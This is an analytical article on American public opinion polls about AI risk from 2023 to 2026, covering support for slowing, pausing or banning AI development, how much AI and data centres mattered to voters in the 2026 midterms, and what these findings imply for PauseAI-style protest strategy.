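# Public opinion polling on AI risk and what it implies for protest strategy

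## What have polls since 2023 asked about AI risk, and what did people answer?

Since 2023, pollsters have found that large majorities of Americans want artificial intelligence (AI) development to slow down, but few name AI as the country's main problem or take any action over it. Supporters and critics of street protest against AI companies disagree, respectively, about whether these polls are a sign that the public is ready for a movement or that its worry is shallow.

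Polls have asked about worries ranging from lost jobs and harm to children to the loss of human control over AI systems, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. They have also asked about three demands that headlines often conflate. A slowdown means developing AI more slowly, a pause means halting advanced development for a time, and a ban means forbidding it. Support differs considerably among the three, and it also depends on who ran the poll, whom they surveyed and what other options they offered.

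### How to read a poll

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability-based panel, they pick people at random from the whole population and invite them to answer surveys over a long period. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, and the pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. If the sample has too few people without a degree, for instance, each of their answers counts for more.

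Random panels need weighting too, because some groups answer more readily than others. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. This corrects imbalances on those traits, but not differences that nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may well differ from other people in how they feel about technology, which could bias polls about AI even after weighting. AP-NORC and the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, use probability-based panels, while YouGov (2026), the company behind many of the best-known AI polls, uses an opt-in panel.

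AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, which is about 2.1 points for this survey. (The 98 is 1.96 standard errors multiplied by 50, the spread in percentage points of a question that splits people evenly.)

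AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 interviews, compared with 2.1 points for a simple random sample of that size. Most of the difference comes from weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others'. As a result, the interviews provide about as much information as 1,140 from a simple random sample. With a 2.9-point margin, the 64% result means roughly 61% to 67%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes its design effect, which measures this loss of precision. Its summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults had a design effect of 1.67. Multiplying the simple margin of 2.7 points by the square root of 1.67 gives the 3.5 points that Annenberg reports.

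The margin of error doesn't account for badly worded questions. Its formula also assumes random selection, so it doesn't strictly apply to opt-in panels. A margin reported for such a poll is reliable only if weighting has made the volunteers behave like a random sample. Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in the questions, and a campaign group has little reason to publicise unfavourable results.

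### The record from 2023 to 2026

In an often-quoted August 2023 poll, YouGov surveyed voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that does research and polling on AI regulation. It found that 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a round-up by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes both figures, along with a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry. The two 72% results measure different opinions, since a person can want stricter rules without wanting slower development.

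By then pollsters were putting trade-offs into their questions. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 80% of adults said it should. (Public Citizen is again the source for both polls.) In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

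In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The institute had organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

During 2026 several pollsters asked whether AI is moving too fast. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said AI was advancing too quickly. In May The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", and 71% said it was moving too fast. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked a new sample of 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 65% said too quickly.

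Two more surveys came out in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and also reported that most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The other survey was the AP-NORC poll that produced the 64% figure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story on that poll, adds that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

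### Why 72%, 71% and 64% are not a trend

The 72% of August 2023, the 71% of May 2026 and the 64% of September 2026 measure three different things, so they don't show that worry is declining. The 2023 poll asked voters what they wanted to happen. The Economist/YouGov poll asked adult citizens to judge the pace of AI. AP-NORC asked all adults for a similar judgement about AI technology in the United States, using a randomly recruited panel instead of a volunteer one. People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want anybody to slow it down.

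The two Economist/YouGov polls show how much the answer options can affect a result. The share of respondents who were concerned fell from 71% in May to 65% within three weeks. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is about 5, and the fall is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. But the May poll offered only three answers, while the later one also offered "don't know", which 12% chose. Excluding them, which assumes they would have split like everyone else, turns the fall into a small rise.

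| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know or not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

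By this measure, Pew's 63%, the lowest raw figure of the four, becomes the highest. AP-NORC's result does differ from the others, mainly because 8% of its respondents thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% elsewhere. Asking about AI "in the U.S." may have made respondents think of competition with China, or opinion may have shifted by the autumn. Four polls with different designs are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

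YouGov conducted The Economist's polls, the AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey and the May 2026 survey on AI by CBS News (2026), so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate pollsters would be.

The best available trend data, based on asking the same question of the same kind of sample, are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). It tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the share was 52%, and the next three readings were 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. The share has therefore barely changed since August 2023, even though AI systems have become much more capable and much more widely used.

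General concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed at about that level, while pessimism about specific effects has grown in the past year or two. On the same Pew panel, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year before, and that 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54%. In the annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, nearly 4 in 10 adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor. Gallup (2026) notes that this rise followed two years of improving attitudes.

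### Slowdown, pause and ban

Support for a slowdown is the best established of the three, since different pollsters with different panels all find a majority for it or for something similar. Most respondents also support it when the question names a downside. In Gallup's poll, 80% accepted slower development, and in Fox's, 8 in 10 rejected a faster race with China. Those downsides affect the country in general, but neither question mentioned one that respondents would feel themselves, such as more expensive services or losing a chatbot. Pew found in February that about half of US adults now use chatbots.

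In the Future of Life Institute's survey, as reported by Public Citizen, 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If both questions went to the full sample, at least 37% said yes to both, even though the two policies conflict if taken literally. It seems more likely that many people were approving of caution in whatever form the question offered it. Far fewer, 17%, said that "expert-level" AI should never be developed.

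The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026 puts this to a better test, because it made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies. Pollsters call this a forced-choice question. One option would require AI companies to build in safety and security measures. Another, labelled a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had shown them to be safe. That is really a pause. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

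- the temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%
- required safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%
- required safety standards beat the temporary ban by 66% to 21%

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to some rules, even though the same people answered and the ban was described the same way both times. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Answers about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, followed the same pattern. If the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% would keep one out of their area, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

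The AI Policy Institute's report describes its central questions as including the counterargument, but the full wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has no counterargument in any of these three. Respondents chose after reading only a description of each policy, so it would be a mistake to attribute that drop to the downsides of a ban. The 21% could be even lower if the question said that a ban might let China take the lead or delay new medicines.

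Other items in the survey set out both sides, and there support for oversight was lower but still exceeded opposition. Voters backed government testing of advanced models by 59% to 23% when also given critics' warning that it could slow American AI development. They backed working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55% to 26% when given the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was much higher for one-sided statements that voters were asked to agree or disagree with. 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These are different policies, so the gap is not purely an effect of wording, but a campaigner could quote the 82% and a critic the 55% from the same two-day survey of the same voters.

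The 82% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the 21% who chose a temporary ban. A rule against building smarter-than-human AI until its makers can control it is a kind of pause, yet at least 61% of the sample agreed with it and did not choose the temporary ban when safety standards were another option. The ban had a lower threshold, since it covered any AI more powerful than existing systems, and its wording included "ban" and "illegal".

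Most Americans do not accept that disaster is certain, however, even though most accept that the danger is real enough to guard against. In the later Economist/YouGov poll, only 22% agreed (7% strongly) that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die", while 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, which began ten days later, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it.

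### Can one trust the AI Policy Institute's numbers?

Much of the evidence on pauses and bans comes from the AI Policy Institute, so it needs checking against other organisations' polls. The institute describes its research as independent, but it specialises in AI policy, writes its own questions, and uses titles like *The AI Safety Majority* that state a conclusion. It also bought its June sample from opt-in web panels.

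The survey's result on the general direction of opinion is close to Pew's. It found 56% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's poll that month. On regulation, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Quinnipiac's 74% is consistent with that finding.

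The institute's 78% shows that people reject having no regulation, but it is a poor guide to how strict they want the rules to be. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a university survey from August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. The institute's figures for required standards over no regulation were about 20 points higher in each party, at 82% and 77%. Strict regulation is a stronger demand than basic safeguards, and hardly anyone wants no regulation.

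The institute's findings on age are more doubtful. In its survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. Pew, which used a random sample, found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48% against 37% of those aged 50 and over, and Gallup's latest rise in negative views was steepest among the young. These polls asked different questions, and the later Economist/YouGov poll also found younger adults somewhat more relaxed about the pace of AI (YouGov, 2026). But both surveys that found young people calmer used volunteers, and young people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. The 41% is therefore a weak basis for planning student recruitment.

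### The party gap

Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between the parties varies by poll. YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held this view in May, and that 71% and 66% did three weeks later. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Differences in panel and wording could explain part of this wider gap. Politics could also explain some of it, since President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI development, and voters often follow their party's leader on questions they have not thought much about. No pollster has yet repeated an identical question about pace often enough to show how much each factor contributed.

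Other polls also suggest that the parties are moving in opposite directions. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, that had fallen to 61% of Republicans and risen to 74% of Democrats. In Rutgers polls between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall Rutgers figure hardly changed, so it doesn't show this shift.

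In an AI Policy Institute survey, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. Republicans were only 5 points less likely than Democrats to prefer required safety standards to no regulation. A demand for a pause therefore starts with more partisan support than a demand for safety standards. The institute calls partisan differences negligible on its main safety questions and gives the survey's widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the 17-point gap appears in its own tables.

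In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

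## How much does AI matter to voters compared with other issues?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but a politician can't infer from that how many people will vote based on the issue. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. Someone can strongly dislike a policy without it ever affecting their votes, donations or calls to representatives.

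Officials tend to respond to issues that affect votes, money or complaints. An unpopular position does them little harm if the people who dislike it vote based on other issues, and a small group that cares a great deal can have more influence than a large one that cares less. The AI industry has the money to be such a group. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include prominent Silicon Valley investors, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

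Measures of AI's salience with American voters in autumn 2026 range from 1% to 56%, depending on the question.

### Naming a problem unprompted

Each month Gallup asks a random sample of adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question comes with no list of answers, so people mention only what is already on their minds. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer listed under "advancement of computers/technology" in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 1% the environment.

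The technology figure rounded to zero in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it was 1%. It was 1% again in August and September.

Gallup's category is wider than AI, since it could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. It may also miss some worries about AI. Gallup might count a person who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment, and a person who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill under the cost of living. But only 1% of people named unemployment in September too, so adding all of them would bring the total to only about 2%. A one-answer limit doesn't explain the low figure either, because the September answers add up to 133%. Many people named more than one problem, but AI was rarely even the second.

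The environment has had large campaign organisations and its own federal agency for half a century, but it scores no higher on this question than technology does. So a low score doesn't prove that an issue lacks committed supporters.

### Picking from a list

Other pollsters give people a list of issues, which reminds them of ones they might not have thought of, but AI still comes near the bottom. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the November midterms that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. Mills reports the figure without the full list of options, which could matter because a voter angry about the effect of data centres on electricity bills might well choose "cost of living" if it is available.

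Two polls that asked about data centres instead of AI got slightly higher results. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). At the end of that month, the polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters, and 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and had an interest in a low number, but NBC's matching result makes TrueDot's easier to believe.

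About 4 in 10 voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

### Rating one issue at a time

The results are very different when pollsters ask about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that AI data centres were "a major factor for over half of voters". In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Exit polls survey people who have just voted, although the American networks now add online and telephone interviews.

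The CBS and NBC results may come from the same poll. In 2025 CBS News, NBC, the Associated Press and three other news organisations shared one poll by the research company SSRS. The 2026 figures suggest that they did so again, as CBS and NBC both found 76% opposed to a data centre in their own community. In the AP Voter Poll, about 1 in 4 voters called AI data centres crucial, which almost matches NBC's 23%. The AP figure seems low because it leaves out everyone who said "major".

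Rating an issue as crucial or major is not the same as putting it first, because people can give the same high rating to as many issues as they like. In NBC's exit poll, as Lundry reports, the shares calling each issue a crucial or major factor were:

- government corruption, 90%
- the cost of living, 89%
- the war in Iran, 74%
- immigration enforcement, 73%
- AI and data centres, 56%

These percentages add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to almost four of the five issues. A question about the most important issue makes voters pick one, and they rarely pick data centres. Similarly, 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but AP-NORC didn't ask them what they would give up for it or whether it mattered more to them than their rent.

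Asking about a single issue also suggests to respondents that it ought to matter. TrueDot tested this by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Random assignment made the two halves comparable, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording, and the sponsor's interest is less of a concern here. But the 33% may be too low, because a yes-or-no question makes it easy for people to dismiss a minor influence.

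### What people did at the ballot box

Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres on 3 November. The side opposing development won 40 of 41, by the count that Mills gives: voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry, who built a tracker for these votes, counted 47 measures in ten states and 46 wins for the restricting side, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Both name Harwood, North Dakota, as the only exception. (Reason, writing the day after the election, reported two exceptions among 41.)

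The results are strong evidence of what people in those places think, but weaker evidence of how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Local measures are voted on separately, so people who had come to vote for Congress could reject a data centre without giving up anything else they wanted. The places were also not typical. Many were towns where a project or a dispute already existed, and all 47 measures together drew only about 260,000 votes.

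The effort people put into getting a measure onto the ballot is better evidence that they cared. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

Support for restrictions also depended on how concrete the question was. The restricting side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area, but 51% in votes on procedural rules that never mentioned data centres. In a Stockton University poll, which Lundry also cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

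It is harder to tell whether the issue changed votes for candidates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "boosters" of AI. But Republicans in Congress tended to support data centres, and the party had a bad year, so most of its defeated members would probably have been boosters anyway. A more useful analysis would compare them with Republicans who kept their seats. Reason, which argues that this was a data centre election, concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to distinguish themselves on the issue.

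In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but most Republicans still voted for their party's candidates. Either party loyalty mattered more to them than the issue, or their own candidate also opposed data centres.

Politicians nevertheless behaved as if the issue could lose them votes. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). At the *Newsweek* event that Mills covered, a Democratic campaign adviser said that Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Pennsylvania governor who was re-elected, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. An issue that few voters rank first can still worry an incumbent in a close race if people complain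 loudly about it.

### How one voter can give all these answers

A hypothetical voter lives in an Ohio town where a company wants to build a data centre. When Gallup asks for the country's main problem, the voter says prices, because the electricity bill has gone up. When another pollster offers a list that includes both the economy and AI, the voter picks the economy for the same reason. When an exit poll asks how much data centres mattered, the voter says they were a major factor, as were corruption and the cost of living. On the ballot itself, the voter chooses a Democrat or a Republican for Congress, probably from the same party as last time, and votes against the data centre further down the ballot.

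These answers are consistent. If most voters in the town think this way, AI will score about 1% on the open-ended question and on the list, over half of voters will call data centres a factor, and the local measure will pass easily. The voter may have no opinion about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

### Data centres, jobs and extinction

People who vote against data centres are mostly worried about costs and resources. When TrueDot asked about concerns over data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Boudreau's September survey for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a similar order, with 44% concerned about energy use and utility costs and 38% about water (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). Counting the local victories as votes for AI safety would be a mistake.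 Some wider unease about AI probably contributed, as the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued at the *Newsweek* event, but the 15% who chose harms from AI in TrueDot's poll suggest that it was not most voters' main concern.

It is harder to assess how much voters care about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that most adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the long run, but only 1% named unemployment to Gallup in September, which suggests that few see this as a problem today. The campaign adviser quoted by Mills heard a lot of fear about AI from younger union members in Michigan, so the issue may already matter to some groups. If layoffs spread, concern about AI could rise quickly, but pollsters might record it as worry about the economy.

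Extinction from AI has the least measured support as a priority. In a 2023 US poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, posted on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. The poll measured beliefs about likelihood, not directly how much the issue matters to voters. Respondents could pick only one cause, so the 4% excludes anyone who thought AI the second most likely. The poll is also old, given how much AI has changed since 2023, but the 2026 polls give no sign that extinction has become a priority for many voters. Gallup would most likely have counted anyone who named it in the 1% for technology, along with everyone who named any other problem with computers.

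### Did salience rise during 2026?

AI has probably become more important to voters, from a very low level. The best evidence is a repeated Navigator question, in which the share naming AI as a policy priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. Respondents could choose several priorities, which is why the figure is so much higher than Gallup's. A nine-point rise is much larger than chance would produce in national polls of ordinary size. AI was still far behind the cost of living at 60%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and healthcare at 38%.

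Opinion on data centres changed even more. Boudreau reports that opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% to 58% over the same nine months, and that strong opposition more than doubled, from 17% to 36%. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of adults extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year. These results are consistent with a rise in salience, since people with strong opinions are more likely to act on them, but the polls measured opinion and not salience itself.

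Gallup's figures are too imprecise to confirm or rule out such a rise. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, with a margin of error of 4 points, which makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 600. In 600 interviews, half a percent is three people and 1% is six. If the true share stays at around half a percent, the published figure will move between zero and 1% because of chance and rounding. The share would have to reach about 2% before a single month's poll could clearly show an increase.

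Two consecutive readings of 1%, after only one in the previous seven months, are at most weak evidence of a small increase. Gallup had already recorded 1% in December 2025, before the rise that Navigator found.

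## How do supporters and critics of protest each argue from the polls?

Supporters and critics of protest mostly accept the same poll results. They disagree about whether officials would act if worried voters were louder, and about what those voters would end up demanding.

The main organisations behind the protests are PauseAI, an international network of volunteer groups that began in 2023, and PauseAI US, a separate American organisation that Holly Elmore runs. Both want a halt to the development of the most advanced AI until developers know how to make it safe. The argument for protest has four steps:

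1. Most people already want AI development to slow down.
2. Officials ignore them because they are quiet.
3. Protest makes AI more salient and shows worried people that they are not alone.
4. A movement has to exist before an AI incident in order to make use of it.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that most people already want AI slowed, so a lack of public support is not what prevents a pause. The fullest case for the other three steps is in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 forum post by da Rui and Fournes that also asks for donations. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI US describes its members as part of "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI" and says on its donation page that its work makes public demand for a slowdown visible.

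### Do 70% of Americans want a pause?

The 70% figure is a little high. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 US adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. That pause would last only until stronger regulations were in place, while PauseAI's would last until AI was safe and under democratic control, which could take much longer. PauseAI also cites support for slowing AI development as support for its proposal to halt it.

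Critics say that agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and that people may change their minds when they hear a counter-argument. Two American polls from 2023, collected by the research group AI Impacts, suggest that support for slowing AI depends more on what alternatives people are offered than on whether they hear counter-arguments. When Data for Progress gave people a message for slowing AI and a message against it, 56% supported slowing and 35% opposed it. But when Public First also offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39% chose that, 33% chose to slow down and 11% chose to accelerate. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute similarly found that most voters preferred safety standards to a temporary ban.

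The Public First result may be out of date, since a smaller share of people in the 2026 polls said the pace of AI was about right. Only repeating the 2023 question would show whether it is.

Supporters can reply that large majorities still chose slower development when Gallup and Fox mentioned a downside. They can also point to evidence that people approve of campaigning itself. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists a Sentience Institute survey in which 71.3% of Americans supported public campaigns to slow AI development. The same list includes a less helpful result from the AI Policy Institute, in which 49% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI and 20% opposed it. Such a treaty is closer to what PauseAI wants than a general slowdown is, but support for it falls just short of a majority.

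Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, doesn't think his polls show that people want AI stopped. He told *Time*, according to Todayville, that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people want AI development with guardrails.

PauseAI's claim to majority support would be much stronger if a pause beat safety standards in a forced-choice question that also mentioned a personal drawback, such as waiting years for a better chatbot. If respondents again chose safety standards by 66% to 21%, PauseAI could claim majority support for caution but not for a pause.

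### Do officials ignore the majority because it is quiet?

Da Rui and Fournes describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing on AI risk convincing and then does nothing, because her voters never write to her about it. They say they encountered a real case in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. In the comments, a volunteer from PauseAI Australia recalls a politician's staffer saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although Australian surveys showed widespread concern.

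These anecdotes are plausible, but asking for more public support is also a polite way to refuse. Officials sometimes act without that support, and a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out that the US administration had banned Anthropic's model Fable with no visible public campaign behind the decision. Fournes conceded that politicians can act without a constituency, but argued more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs organised support because it goes against the interests of both industry and governments. He added that if an executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the decision just as quickly.

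The same commenter thought that surveys alone might persuade legislators and candidates. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) includes a result that should interest them: 76% of American voters, including 71% of Republicans, would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. But respondents learned nothing else about the candidate, and few voters rank AI above other issues.

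The policy commentator Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that public opinion was already affecting AI policy before anyone organised it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, partly, he thinks, because opposition to it looked spontaneous. He argues that if donors fund a movement, its opponents can dismiss all public concern as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Supporters have told him that votes count whoever motivated them. He replies that politicians treat a movement as a sign of what many more people think, and aren't after the few thousand votes inside it.

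Independent polls weaken this objection, because the industry can't call Pew's random sample astroturf, as it can a march. Polls are less useful for showing that voters care enough to act, which a march would be meant to show.

Pollsters could test this reasoning by asking legislators to estimate how many of their constituents want AI slowed. If the estimates were far too low, making the majority visible might change what legislators do. If they were about right, legislators would be ignoring a majority they already know about, and its silence would matter only as a sign that those voters don't care much.

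### Does seeing other protesters bring people out?

Da Rui and Fournes expect a cascade in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next, because people who think their worry is unusual keep it to themselves.

Suppose ten people in a town all want AI slowed, but each will protest only after seeing a certain number of others do so. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person goes out alone, the next joins, and eventually all ten are protesting. But if the person who needed to see one other protester needs to see two, the first person stays alone. All ten hold the same opinion in both cases, so a poll about AI would give the same result in a town on the verge of mass protest as in one where almost nobody will turn up.

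*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, uses this model to argue against protesting too soon, on the grounds that a cascade needs widespread awareness first and most people had no real opinion about AI. An early protest would therefore make "those crazy fringe protestors" their first contact with the idea of extinction. Since persuasion tends to work best the first time, a bad first impression would make later attempts harder.

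The polls contradict part of this argument. About half of Americans had been more concerned than excited about AI since August 2023, so they did have an opinion. The worry makes more sense for the extinction message. Even in 2026, 28% of Americans were unsure whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and they may still be forming a first impression.

In the comments on that post, Elmore replied that there was no evidence for the supposed backfire and that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests". Another commenter had taken part in campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station, which began with large protests. He thought a movement that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start growing. Others answered that the station protests drew on a long history of environmental organising in southern Germany.

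The evidence on whether protests are growing is mixed. Elmore said attendance at the San Francisco protests had stayed about the same, while Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said in a press release (PauseAI, 2026) that each of its protests was bigger than the last. But a protest can raise salience without growing if journalists cover it. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners can learn from protests against genetically modified food, found that small protests on both issues received outsized media coverage.

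Pollsters could usefully ask respondents what percentage of other people they think want AI slowed. If most guessed 30% or 40%, a protest could reveal a lot of hidden agreement. If most guessed 70%, they would already know that many others agreed with them, and must have some other reason for not protesting. Researchers could directly test the claim that protests backfire by showing footage of a PauseAI march to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone in the sample about AI.

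### Does the movement have to come before the incident?

Supporters of protest don't expect steady growth to be enough. Da Rui and Fournes use "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase from the social movement writers Mark and Paul Engler, to describe a sudden surge of participation after a triggering event. They argue that only an organisation with trained people, contacts and a clear demand can turn the surge into policy before it fades. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for this purpose. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. Volunteers said they found it useful, but that doesn't show that it changed policy.

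A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the best example. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany saw mass protests because it had a strong environmental movement, while countries without one saw almost none. The comparison is suggestive, but Germans may also have been more hostile to nuclear power before the accident, and the effect of that opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the movement. *Go Mobilize* likewise finds that trigger events were crucial in turning Europe against genetically modified food, but says it is unclear whether AI will have any.

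Frequent polling after a serious AI incident would help show whether campaigners need to organise before one. If the share of people naming AI as the main problem jumped and then fell back within weeks, supporters would be right to organise early. If it jumped and stayed high, campaigners could organise afterwards, and if it didn't move, there would be no surge in concern to use. Gallup's monthly question could detect only a large jump.

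### What would louder voters ask for?

In a later article, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht predicts that AI will become a major political issue and that this will mostly make AI policy worse. Once that happens, he expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and politicians to tie AI to the issues they already campaign on. His example is the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction, which he calls "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea".

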